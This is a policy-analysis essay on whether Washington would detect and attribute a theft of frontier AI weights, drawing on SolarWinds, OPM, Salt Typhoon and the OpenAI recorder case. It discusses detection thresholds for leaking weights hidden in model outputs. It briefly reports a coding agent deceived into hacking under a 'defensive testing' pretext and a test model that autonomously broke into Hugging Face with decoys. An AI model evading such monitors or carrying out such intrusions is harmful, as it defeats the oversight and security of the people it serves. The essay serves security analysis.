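Identical copies of a model don't always give identical answers, because chips round numbers slightly differently. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found at least one mismatch in 41% to 87% of honest answers, depending on the model. A single mismatch therefore doesn't justify alerting the security team or the White House. They also tested a simple alarm, based on Rinberg and colleagues' categories, that went off at the first word classed as dangerous. It flagged nearly all the honest traffic and completely missed the cruder of their two simulated attacks.

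Their own method adds up weak evidence over many answers and keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%. When the simulated attacker didn't know the seed, the method raised the alarm every time, typically after 6 to 14 answers. An attacker who knew the seed was much harder to catch. Within 250 answers, the method always caught such an attacker hiding about 0.026 bits per token on one model, but never caught one hiding 0.030 bits per token on another.

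Such a slow leak is nearly useless for stealing a frontier model. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking 3 terabytes would take about 800 trillion tokens, more than three years of output for a text service with 100 million users, even if every answer carried stolen data. But the check doesn't protect small secrets, as Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues note. Leaking a kilobyte of algorithmic secrets would take only about 270,000 tokens, the length of two or three novels.

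Keri Warr, who works at Anthropic, co-wrote both papers, so at least one leading lab is working on the problem. But none of this would have caught the theft in AI 2027, because those thieves send the file directly over the data centre's connections, without using the model's answers.

### How long intruders stay unnoticed

No state is known to have stolen a frontier model, so the best comparison is with ordinary intrusions. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), from the Google-owned security company Mandiant, covers attacks the company investigated in 2025. The median intruder went unnoticed for 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage, the median was 122 days. Intrusions with BRICKSTORM, a stealthy malware, lasted 393 days on average.

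The victims first found signs of the intrusion themselves in 52% of cases. Outsiders told them in 34%, and in the other 14% the attackers announced themselves, as extortionists do. A state that has stolen weights won't announce itself to demand a ransom, so those cases can be excluded. Outsiders were first to notice in about 40% of the rest.

AI 2027 needs the theft to be discovered within a month of the weights leaving, whereas Mandiant counts from the intruder's first entry, so these figures are not directly comparable with the scenario. Half of the espionage cases took at least four months to discover. Chinese spies in AI 2027 have been inside OpenBrain for years before the theft, which would count as an extremely long intrusion even if the company noticed the transfer within minutes. Copying terabytes also produces far more traffic than quietly reading email for four months.

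Long intrusions are also hard to reconstruct, because many companies keep their activity logs for only 90 days and skilled intruders erase what they can. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) adds that many of the network devices these groups target store very little data, so investigators may find few traces. A lab could therefore learn that someone had been inside without being able to tell whether the weights had left. Mandiant says that companies in this position may have to assume and disclose the worst case. A worst-case assumption would give the President a much weaker basis for retaliation than the clear alarm in the scenario.

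### SolarWinds

The best-documented example of a slow discovery is the Russian operation against SolarWinds, a Texan company whose Orion software many federal agencies used to monitor their networks. According to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021), the intruders got into the company in September 2019 and started with a trial run. From February 2020 they hid a back door in Orion's updates, and nearly 18,000 customers received it. The later GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022) cites SolarWinds' chief executive for an earlier date, January 2019. (The GAO is Congress's audit office.)

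The US government missed the SolarWinds breach, although the Justice Department came close to discovering it. In late May 2020, the department noticed a server running a trial version of Orion contacting an unfamiliar system, but officials didn't realise what they had found, according to Wired reporting quoted in Schneier's *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier*.

The security company FireEye, which then owned Mandiant, discovered the operation that November because it had been hacked too. Its chief executive described how in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc.* (Mandia, 2021). A system had flagged that an employee's account had registered a second phone for login codes. This is common when a popular new phone comes out, but FireEye's staff checked with the employee, who hadn't registered one. Over 100 people investigated, and after running out of other leads, they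 took apart the SolarWinds software and found the back door.

By then, they had been in FireEye's network for several months. Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for ‘several months’ in FireEye’s network* reports Mandia's testimony that the intruders were active for three hours one day, then inactive for a week. At the same hearing, Senator Mark Warner said the government's multibillion-dollar cybersecurity effort had failed to detect the hack (The Washington Times, 2021). The operation compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. Mandia told the House that the victims did not know until law enforcement or a business partner told them.

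FireEye and the government acted quickly once FireEye understood what it had found. FireEye disclosed its own breach on 8 December, told SolarWinds about the back door on 12 December and published the details the next day. The government ordered federal agencies to act that same day, and three days later the National Security Council set up a group to coordinate the response. The group was set up about three weeks after the odd phone registration, but at least nine months after the back door went in.

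SolarWinds is more like the theft of algorithmic secrets than the theft of weights, because the spies wanted selected information and could take it in small amounts. But it shows that detection can depend heavily on whether someone follows up a minor alert, and an AI lab might react to one as FireEye did or as the Justice Department did.

### The thefts nobody finds

All these figures leave out intrusions that nobody ever discovers. Suppose victims eventually find 60 of every 100 espionage intrusions, and find half of those 60 within 122 days. An investigator who sees only the discovered cases would put the chance of discovery within 122 days at 50%, when it is really 30%. Nobody knows how many intrusions go undiscovered, so nobody can properly correct the estimate.

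The figures are also skewed in the other direction, because companies call in Mandiant when they have a serious problem. A security team that blocks an intruder within an hour may never need outside investigators, so many quick successes are missing too. For slow espionage, though, the undiscovered cases probably distort the figures more, because the people behind them are the best at hiding.

No state is known to have stolen frontier weights. That is some evidence against a noisy theft, which somebody would probably have noticed, but little evidence against a quiet one.

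Dean's poll gave slightly less than even odds that the US government would learn of a weight theft within a month. That seems reasonable if nothing is known about how the thief works. The estimate is probably too low for a two-hour bulk transfer out of a lab that expects to be a target, and too high for a leak spread over several months.

### From the lab to the White House

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's leaders simply tell the White House.

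OpenAI did not report a 2023 breach to the FBI or any other law enforcement agency, according to *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times report reprinted by The Star. Early that year, a hacker got into the company's internal messaging systems and copied details of its technology from a staff forum, but didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives told employees about the breach at a meeting in April 2023, and the public found out in July 2024. The account comes from two people who spoke anonymously.

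The executives kept the breach from the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also saw no danger to national security, because they believed the hacker was acting alone and knew of no links to another state. They may well have been right, but they decided this without the FBI, which was better placed to check. A lab that reports a theft only once it suspects a state has to work out who the thief is without help from the people best able to find out.

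Other companies have their own reasons to keep quiet. Mandia told Congress in 2021 that hacked companies fear class-action lawsuits, a falling share price and bad publicity. He wanted the government to let them report breaches confidentially, with legal protection.

A lab would find it much harder to keep quiet about stolen weights than about stolen forum posts, and labs now have closer ties to the government. OpenAI's board has included Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, since 2024. In AI 2027, OpenBrain has selfish reasons to report the theft, because the executive branch is almost the only body that can stop the company and might find out anyway. OpenBrain has already shown Agent-2 to the National Security Council that month, so officials know at once what China has taken.

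That last condition may not hold in reality. The Cipher Brief opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* warns that American leaders might learn about a powerful internal model only after someone has stolen it. The lab would then have to explain what the model could do before officials could judge how serious the theft was.

The law doesn't close this gap. Under California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, unauthorised access to model weights or their exfiltration counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Large developers must report these incidents within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report within 24 hours to a suitable authority, which can be a law enforcement agency (Mayer Brown, 2025). The state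 publishes only anonymised totals once a year.

A stolen American model running quietly in a Chinese data centre would injure nobody at first, so SB 53 would not require the lab to report the theft. If the model later helped to kill someone, the lab might have to report it, but by then it would be too late for a quick response.

New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered stolen weights if the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, so the final law, like California's, may not cover a theft that hurts nobody.

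The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies it gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of weights. These reports go to the European Commission's AI Office, not to the US government, though EU officials might well tell Washington about the theft of an American model.

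Whether the White House hears of a theft within days depends mostly on contracts, personal relationships and the company's own judgement. The Pentagon could easily put a duty to report into a contract like OpenBrain's. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked better sharing of information and incident reports between labs, industry and government as the second-highest priority in AI security, after a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage. They evidently don't think the existing channels are enough.

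The government might also find out first. American intelligence agencies could pick up signs of the theft inside Chinese networks and then warn the lab, as law enforcement warned some of the SolarWinds victims. In that case, the government would know about the theft even if the company didn't want to report it.

### Reasons to expect a quick discovery

AI 2027 makes a good case that weights are easier to guard than the emails and documents that spies usually take, because the file is enormous and a lab knows exactly what it has to protect. Brown and colleagues point out that servers running a model have only one job, so unusual traffic should be easier to spot than on an office network. But they add that the workload varies so much that it could hide an intruder.

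A theft would be easier to notice if only a few systems and people had access to the weights, but labs haven't always limited access this way. Dean assumes that at the end of 2024, about 1,000 employees at a leading lab could interact with the weights in their daily research. Labs have good reason to cut this number as their models become more valuable. A model kept for internal use, like Agent-2, also needs fewer connections to the outside world than one with millions of customers.

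AI monitors are probably the strongest reason to think that thefts would be noticed more often than the past record suggests. An AI system can follow up every minor alert, even routine ones such as phone registrations, while having human analysts do so would cost more than any company would pay. With such a system, the Justice Department might have understood in May 2020 what its server was doing. But the thieves would also have AI, and the monitors would still have to avoid raising too many false alarms.

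Investigators might also recognize a stolen model once it is in use. Brown and colleagues tested a hidden mark in the weights that records when and where the copy was made. Adding it took a tenth of a second, and the mark survived further training, though they didn't test whether a thief could deliberately remove it. But an investigator needs the weights to read the mark. China would have little reason to publish a stolen model, so American spies might have to steal the weights back before they could check them.

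Without the file, Washington would have to use sudden improvements in Chinese AI to judge whether a theft had occurred. A big jump in capability would attract attention, but perhaps only months after the theft, once China had enough copies running to benefit from them. The jump would also have other possible explanations. A Chinese lab could have obtained a few important algorithmic secrets, had a good idea of its own, or distilled an American model, which would make the lab's model give similar answers.

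## Would Washington know which state was responsible?

Before retaliating, the President has to decide which country stole the weights, though a lab can tighten its security without knowing. In AI 2027, he orders cyberattacks on DeepCent in the same month as the theft, so he must have concluded within weeks that China was responsible.

Attribution, the work of establishing who was responsible, involves four questions:

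1. Which machines did the thieves use?
2. Which people operated those machines or helped from inside?
3. Which organisation did those people work for?
4. Which state, if any, ordered or paid for the operation?

In the theft of Agent-2, the machines involved would include the servers that leaked the file and the computers that received the first pieces. One of the people involved might be the employee whose administrator access the thieves used. That employee's handler might work for an intelligence agency or a private contractor. After identifying the machines, the people and the handler's employer, investigators would still have to establish whether Beijing was responsible.

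Investigators may identify the computer or person involved in a theft without learning who was behind it. Hackers usually send their traffic through rented or hijacked computers in other countries, so an address in Singapore reveals little about who they are. Camera footage can identify an employee but may not show whether anyone was paying him. Investigators may also recognise an organisation from code it has used before, even if they never learn the name of anyone who works there.

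In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2014) describe attribution as reducing uncertainty on three levels, and argue against treating it as a purely technical problem that investigators either solve or don't. On the tactical level, investigators work out how the intruders got in and what they did. On the operational level, they piece together the whole operation and the kind of attacker behind it. On the strategic level, leaders judge who was responsible, why they did it and what response it deserves.

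"Attributing Cyber Attacks", a 2015 paper by Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan, argues that attribution is "what states make of it". A government that cares more about an intrusion can put more analysts, money and spies on the case, so the theft of the country's best AI model would probably get an exceptionally thorough investigation. This makes the attribution in AI 2027 more plausible. But the quality of attribution also depends on how much time investigators have, and in the story the President gives them very little.

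### What the "unmistakable" signs show

In the scenario's short summary on the *AI 2027* website, China steals the weights, "but the U.S. government realizes", which covers both detection and attribution. If the "unmistakable" signs in the main story point to great skill, they are good evidence that some state was involved, but much weaker evidence of which one, since Russia is after the same model.

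Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that China commits 700 of 1,000 successful thefts of the leading American model, Russia 150, other states 100, and criminals or lone insiders the remaining 50. Suppose also that signs of state-level skill appear in 80% of the Chinese and Russian thefts, 60% of those by other states and 4% of the rest.

That leaves 742 thefts with such signs, and states committed 740 of them. The signs raise the chance that some state was responsible from 95% to 99.7%, so it is fair to call state involvement "unmistakable". But they raise the chance that China was responsible only from 70% to 75%.

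Suppose investigators also find traces in the lab's network of a hacking group already linked to China. Assume such traces turn up in half of thefts by China and in 5% of thefts by others, who may plant them to frame China. The probability that China was responsible then rises to 97%.

That result depends heavily on the 5% figure. A Russian agency that expected everyone to suspect China would have good reason to plant Chinese clues. And if both countries' hackers were in OpenBrain's network at once, investigators might find real traces of a Chinese intrusion even if Russia had taken the file. If Chinese traces turned up in 25% of the thefts that China did not commit, China's share would be only 86%.

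| Evidence | China | Russia | Other states | Criminals and insiders | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A theft has happened | 700 | 150 | 100 | 50 | 70% |
| It shows state-level skill | 560 | 120 | 60 | 2 | 75% |
| It also has Chinese traces, which are rare in other thefts (5%) | 280 | 6 | 3 | about 0 | 97% |
| It also has Chinese traces, which are common in other thefts (25%) | 280 | 30 | 15 | about 0 | 86% |

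The result also depends on the starting probabilities. If Washington initially thought there was a 50% chance that China was responsible, 30% that Russia was, 15% that another state was and 5% that anyone else was, the signs of skill would raise China's probability to only 55%. Chinese traces would then raise it to 71% if such traces were common in other thefts.

In AI 2027, Washington would have good grounds to start out well above 70% confident that China was responsible. China has a company only six months behind OpenBrain, the chips to run many copies of the model, and a long record of stealing American technology. The President would probably be right to blame China, but mainly because of its motive and record, since the skill of the operation would add little evidence.

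Whether 86% is enough depends on what he wants to do. It would easily justify sending counterintelligence officers to the lab, which would make sense even if Russia were the thief. Before ordering sabotage, he would have to accept about a one-in-seven chance of attacking the wrong country.

AI is also making skill weaker evidence that any state was involved. Woodward and Rogoyski note in *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) that fairly unsophisticated attackers can now rent a capable model to do work that once needed a team of experienced hackers. If the criminals and insiders in the example showed state-level skill in 40% of their thefts instead of 4%, the chance that a state was responsible would fall only slightly, to 97%. But access to such models would let many more criminals attempt the theft, so it would no longer be safe to assume that criminals and insiders commit only 50 of every 1,000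 thefts.

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers in July 2026, but it didn't name the attacker. The week after the disclosure, OpenAI acknowledged that the attack had come from its own test (Wu, 2026, *OpenAI admits AI model hacked Hugging Face, Chinese open-source AI helped investigate*). An investigator could easily have blamed a state, because the intruder had used previously unknown software flaws and created decoys. A foreign intelligence agency is unlikely to acknowledge an attack as OpenAI did.

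### A suspect within days, but no proven state

The OpenAI listening-device case shows how quickly a lab and the FBI can identify a person. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Its contents were encrypted. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) gives the likely installation date as 28 September.

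OpenAI used its own AI models to examine the recorder and trace its origin. The room had no camera when the device was installed, but cameras elsewhere had recorded an engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, near the room nearly a dozen times in September, although he had no business there. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) reports, citing the criminal complaint, that the company added a camera, which filmed him checking behind the television. Staff also opened a bag he had left unattended and found his wallet, his identification and a similar recorder.

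The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October, nine days after OpenAI found the device. Prosecutors charged him with intercepting oral communications, a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

Prosecutors then described several connections to Saudi Arabia, where Alfozan is from. He was in frequent contact with a member of the royal family who had tried several times to recruit him for an AI initiative there, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). He had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October. His wife and infant son left without him. Prosecutors allege that a Saudi military official bought their tickets, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026). The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles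 offered to pay his bail, whatever the amount.

None of these connections shows that the Saudi government asked for the recordings, though together they are suspicious. A prince can try to hire an engineer without asking him to spy, and governments sometimes help citizens who get into trouble abroad. The prosecutors also left the question open, writing in October that Alfozan might have wanted to help his own business prospects, a foreign government "or both".

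By late November, prosecutors were also alleging that Alfozan had photographed confidential files and uploaded files to Dropbox, according to Moon (2026), *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. They had still not shown who, if anyone, had sent him. On 24 November, magistrate judge Alex Tse, who had earlier ordered Alfozan held as a flight risk, allowed his release on a $1 million bond. Tse said, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

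The defence said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that nobody should assume their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which cites CNBC. The day after the judge allowed his release, they asked the court to revoke it. Their motion cited his extensive communications with Saudi officials to argue that he might flee, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026). As of 3 December, more than two months after OpenAI found the recorder, prosecutors had publicly established that Alfozan was in contact with Saudi officials, but not that Saudi Arabia had directed him.

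The evidence of state involvement was stronger in an earlier case, in which two Twitter employees, Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah, gave Saudi officials private information about users, including critics of the government. Abouammo also received payments from a Saudi official and gave the FBI false documents about them. In August 2022, a jury found him guilty of acting as an agent of a foreign government, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*.

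Investigators in the OpenAI case had unusually easy access to evidence, because the suspect was in California and they had the device, the footage and his messages. They would have far less evidence against a hacker in Nanjing. But a criminal court demands more certainty than a President does, and American intelligence agencies may believe things about the Saudi connection that prosecutors can't show a judge. The case is therefore better evidence of how long proof takes than of how long Washington takes to form a view.

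It also fits the AI 2027 theft better than most hacking cases do, because the thieves in that story use an employee's administrator access. If Chinese agents had coerced the employee by threatening relatives, a confession could lead investigators to China in a few days, but an employee who didn't know anyone was using the account could tell investigators almost nothing.

### A contractor with Chinese state clients

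Investigators have to work much harder when there is no employee to arrest. On 26 August 2026, the Justice Department seized the internet domains behind two hacking tools built by a group of contractors that the FBI calls QTFY. QScan searched for computers that might be open to attack. QTRouter relayed traffic through other machines, so that a victim would see the last relay and not the hacker.

*Dark models* (Lee, 2026) links these tools to the Chinese government. QTFY worked for Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology, whose clients included the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, and the People's Liberation Army. Its targets included NASA and the US Senate, and in September 2024 it broke into Energy Department laboratories and the National Institutes of Health.

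QTFY operated for more than eight years, from May 2018 until June 2026, before the Justice Department seized its domains. The seizure came almost two years after the break-ins at the laboratories, whereas AI 2027 allows less than a month.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the scenario. The FBI had connected QTFY to the Chinese state by the time of the seizure at the latest. Agents may have known for years and kept watching, because a group that doesn't know it has been identified keeps revealing its methods and targets. Breaking into a research laboratory is also much less serious than stealing the country's best AI model, so the government would not have given it the same attention.

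The list of clients shows that QTFY's employer worked for the Chinese state, but not which agency, if any, ordered a particular intrusion. States can use contractors to hide who ordered an intrusion. *Honing Cyber Attribution*, a paper on state-directed intrusions, proposes judging how likely a given state is to delegate attacks to outsiders, partly to correct cases in which technical methods point to the wrong culprit.

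If a Chinese contractor stole the weights on its own initiative and then sold them to the Ministry of State Security, Washington would probably still hold Beijing responsible, since Beijing would have bought the model and be using it, and the damage to the American lead would be the same. But an American official who wanted to avoid a confrontation could blame the contractor and treat the theft as a crime. In AI 2027, American officials don't have that option, because China's leaders order the operation themselves and Washington seems to know it.

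### When the attackers run their own AI

When attackers use a company's AI model, the company can see activity the victims can't. In September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using its coding agent to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government bodies. A small number of the attempts succeeded. The hackers had told the model it was doing defensive security testing, and it carried out an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

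Anthropic disclosed the campaign that November and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Because the operators had sent their instructions through its model, Anthropic could study how they worked across all their targets, while a single victim would have seen only its own part of the campaign.

However, outsiders had little way of checking the attribution, because Anthropic's report left out the network addresses, file fingerprints and similar technical data that security companies normally publish so that others can look for the same intruders. Some security researchers criticised the omission. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the data, and it may well have been right about China. Independent analysts noted that the hackers' tools were unsophisticated and mostly open source, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, so a state operation may not be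 recognisable from its tools.

Lee, who works at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, argues that this kind of visibility is disappearing. Chinese hackers can run open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, on their own computers. No American company can then see their instructions or close their accounts. The Chinese companies that release such models don't report on criminal use, so investigators lose a source of evidence.

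He gives the example of an attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026. A tool running up to eight AI agents mapped 21 government systems over four days, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The Israeli security company Dream reconstructed the attack in some detail but could not determine which AI model had carried it out. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the intrusion without naming a source.

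Another of Lee's examples partly undercuts his argument. The Taiwanese security company TeamT5 found that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they started using DeepSeek and other open models for reconnaissance and writing malware. TeamT5 could still tell that the groups were linked to the Chinese state and which models they were using. Hackers who run their own AI still have to send traffic to their victims, and they tend to pursue the same kinds of targets as before.

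Open models take away one source of evidence, which matters most when other evidence is weak. In a theft like the one in AI 2027, the Chinese hackers would probably not use an American company's model anyway, so Washington would have to rely on the lab's records, the employee and its own spies.

The best reply to Lee is that governments have human intelligence, from informants, and signals intelligence, from intercepted communications, and outsiders never see most of either. An informant at DeepCent could report that a large file had arrived. An intercepted call between two officials could settle which state was responsible, even if OpenBrain's investigators had found nothing. The QTFY case may be an example. A Chinese contractor's client list wouldn't normally appear in NASA's server logs, so the FBI probably got it from somewhere else.

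It is hard to say how often such intelligence would arrive in time, because the successes and most of the failures are secret. American agencies might be well informed about China's leading AI company, or they might have lost their best source the year before. The AI Futures Project has imagined both outcomes, and both seem possible. In AI 2027, Washington identifies the thief at once, while in the later scenario it never learns of the Agent-4 theft.

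### Knowing and saying

A government can be confident that China stole a model without saying so publicly. Public attribution, a statement naming the responsible state, is a political decision. It can warn other companies and win allies' support, and it gives the government a public reason for its next steps. But the accused state will deny the theft, and the evidence that would refute the denial may be an intercepted call that intelligence agencies can't reveal without losing access to future calls. An accusation also creates pressure to respond, which a President may not want.

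The President in AI 2027 makes no public accusation, so he needs to convince only himself and his advisers that China is responsible. This makes the plot easier to defend, because a secret cyberattack on DeepCent doesn't require Washington to prove China's guilt to the world.

Washington can be privately confident and still be wrong. In American intelligence reports, "high confidence" describes the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement. A President who hears the phrase in a crisis may take it to mean near certainty. If he also wants to act before DeepCent can use the model, he has little reason to ask what evidence would point to Russia.

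Officials can also speak before the evidence is in. When the Justice Department announced the arrest in the OpenAI case, the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, said it showed why winning the "global super intelligence race" was a matter of national security, although the complaint did not allege spying for a foreign state. Goswami (2026), in *Saudi national arrested over alleged planting of recording device at OpenAI*, saw the FBI's speed and the public announcement as signs of how high the stakes had become for the government and the labs.

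Doubts about attribution would restrain a President who insisted on knowing which state was responsible before he acted. Clayton's statement suggests that a President might not insist on this. The country's top intelligence official invoked the superintelligence race over a recorder behind a television, so a President might act on much less than proof after the theft of the leading American model.

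## How the United States has answered espionage and cyber theft

In AI 2027, the President orders cyberattacks on DeepCent within weeks of concluding that China has the model. American presidents have had to decide how to respond to espionage and cyber theft many times, and they have usually done much less.

### From silence to force

The table lists the possible responses roughly from mildest to most severe, with an American example of each. The order can't be exact, since a private warning may contain a worse threat than a public indictment.

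| Response | American example | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 2014: officials trace intruders to Russia but don't say so publicly | spying on unclassified White House and State Department networks |
| Hardening | 2015: the government cuts the number of privileged accounts on its systems | theft of federal personnel files |
| Private warning | September 2016: President Obama tells President Putin to stop | hacking connected to the US election |
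| Indictment | May 2014: prosecutors charge five Chinese military officers | theft of secrets from U.S. Steel, Westinghouse and others |
| Sanctions | January 2015: new sanctions on North Korea | a destructive attack on Sony Pictures |
| Expulsion | December 2016: 35 Russian diplomats have to leave | interference in the US election |
| Covert sabotage | June 2019: a cyberattack on Iranian military computers | Iran shoots down an American drone |
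| Military signalling | March 1996: two aircraft carrier groups sail towards Taiwan | Chinese missile tests near the island |
| Force | August 2015: a drone strike kills an Islamic State hacker | the war against Islamic State |

The most severe publicly known US responses to theft itself are expulsions. Most of the harsher responses were to other acts, such as wrecking computers, interfering in elections or waging open war. In July 2020 the State Department ordered China to close its consulate in Houston, saying it wanted to protect American intellectual property and private information. In April 2021, about four months after FireEye exposed the SolarWinds operation, President Biden expelled ten Russian diplomats and sanctioned several Russian technology companies. He was also responding to election interference, so SolarWinds alone might have led to a milder response. Seizing hackers' tools,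 as the Justice Department did with QTFY's domains in August 2026, is probably about as severe as an indictment.

The public record may well understate covert sabotage, because neither side has much reason to announce it.

### The Office of Personnel Management

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) keeps the US government's staff records, including security clearance files in which applicants describe their health, finances, relatives and friends. The House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016) dates the first known intrusion to July 2012. In March 2014 an outside party told OPM about a breach. OPM watched the intruder for two months and shut off the intruder's access on 27 May, but it missed a second foothold that an attacker had set up on 7 May with a contractor's login. The attacker used that foothold to copy the clearance files in July and August.

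OPM discovered the theft on 15 April 2015, eight or nine months after the hackers took the files. One of its contractors had noticed traffic to opmsecurity.org, a website registered to "Steve Rogers", the real name of Captain America. The government disclosed the theft of 4.2 million personnel records on 4 June and of more than 20 million background files on 9 July. According to a congressional report described in Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016), OPM kept such poor logs that the country will never know everything it lost.

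Investigators had little doubt that China was responsible. On 25 June, 71 days after the discovery, Director of National Intelligence James Clapper called China the "leading suspect" (Garamone, 2015, *OPM computer attack highlights bigger issue*). In a recording broadcast by New Hampshire Public Radio (2015), he also said, "You have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did," and added that the United States would not have hesitated to do the same. By September he was saying that there were "differing degrees of confidence" about China's role (CyberScoop, *Clapper not optimistic on China cyber deal*).

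The administration decided not to accuse China publicly. Officials gave several reasons in SBS's *US avoids blaming China in data theft*, a reprinted Washington Post report from that July. An accusation might have revealed how American agencies had traced the theft, probably in part through intercepted foreign communications. If prosecutors charged Chinese intelligence officers, China might charge people from the National Security Agency (NSA). Many officials also thought the personnel files of a rival government were a legitimate target. Michael Hayden, a former head of both the NSA and the CIA, said that in China's place he would have stolen such files "in a heartbeat".

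The timing was also awkward because the government revealed the full scale of the OPM theft during the final negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme, in which China was taking part (The Daily Beast, *Team Obama Knows China Is Behind the OPM Hack*).

Then the administration seemed to change its mind. Sanger's *US decides to retaliate against China's hacking* reported around 1 August that officials had concluded they must retaliate, because the theft was so large that the usual practices for espionage did not apply, but could not agree on how. The options ranged from diplomatic protests and expelling known Chinese agents to bigger steps that some officials feared would escalate the hacking between the two countries. One idea under discussion was to attack the Great Firewall, China's internet censorship system. Segal's *Retaliating Against China's Great Firewall* discusses this idea in response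 to Sanger's report.

Fortune (2015), citing Reuters, reported that officials put off sanctions over commercial hacking in September to avoid "casting a shadow" over a state visit by President Xi Jinping. During the visit, Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets to help its companies. The agreement did not cover ordinary spying, so it did not address the OPM breach.

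Clapper gave the final account in January 2017, nearly 21 months after the discovery. The government had responded mainly by warning people about the risks and improving its defences. "We did not retaliate against an act of espionage," he told a senator, according to C4ISRNET's *U.S. intelligence director questioned in Senate over responses to cyberattacks* (2017). He held back partly because he never knew what the other side would do in return.

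By the summer of 2015, Washington had detected the theft, was privately confident that China was behind it and had decided in principle to retaliate, but no visible retaliation had followed. A forecaster who assumed that it would follow once the decision was made would have been wrong in this case.

OPM was a government agency, while OpenBrain is a company, and American officials have long held that states shouldn't steal from companies to help their own. It is unclear whether stealing a frontier model would count as that kind of theft. DeepCent would benefit commercially from the weights, but OpenBrain works for the Pentagon and Beijing wants the model partly for military reasons. Clapper told a U.S. Senate committee that the 2015 agreement covered theft that gave an advantage to Chinese companies "or their defense industries". On his reading, stealing Agent-2 for DeepCent would break the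 agreement. A public response would then be easier to justify, though the United States has usually answered commercial theft with indictments.

### Salt Typhoon

The hacking group Salt Typhoon, which US officials link to China, broke into the networks of major American telephone companies and took data from many targets, including presidential campaigns. US officials began investigating in late spring 2024, and the public learned of the hacking that autumn.

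The first broad response was to have the telecom companies secure their networks. On 3 December 2024, about six months into the investigation, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency told them to keep logs, list their devices and change default passwords. The hackers were still inside some networks, and officials did not yet know how far they had got, according to Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024). The Treasury imposed the first penalty on 17 January 2025, seven or eight months after the investigation began and three days before Biden left office. It sanctioned Sichuan Juxinhe, a Chinese company that it said was directly involved.

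The Trump administration planned to go further and sanction the Ministry of State Security itself, but halted the plan because it wanted to protect the trade truce it had struck with Beijing that autumn, according to NDTV's *US Halted Plans To Sanction Chinese Spy Agency To Maintain Trade Truce* (2025), which summarises a Financial Times report. The administration also decided against major new export controls on China.

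The Salt Typhoon hackers reportedly got into the phones of Donald Trump and JD Vance. In August 2025, the FBI and agencies from about a dozen allied countries publicly named three Chinese companies that had supported the hackers, though naming companies does Beijing little harm. Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* (2025) slightly overstates US inaction when it reports that the administration had made no public response to Salt Typhoon as of December 2025.

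In November 2025 the Federal Communications Commission even withdrew cybersecurity rules for telephone companies that it had adopted because of Salt Typhoon.

In February 2026 an FBI official said that the threat from Salt Typhoon was "still very, very much ongoing" and that the intrusions had affected more than 80 countries, according to CyberScoop's *FBI* (2026). In August, DiMolfetta's *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (2026) reported that three Chinese state-owned carriers still had equipment, data centre space or network ties in the United States, and that one of their networks appeared on routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. Gallagher's *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (2026) found that the government received a warning about weaknesses in the phone networks four years ago.

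Two senators introduced a bill in September 2026 that would have government and industry write voluntary security practices within 18 months of passage. Starks (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*, notes that some officials blame public apathy for the lack of momentum. If Congress had passed the bill on the day it was introduced, the practices might not have been ready until March 2028, almost four years after the investigation began.

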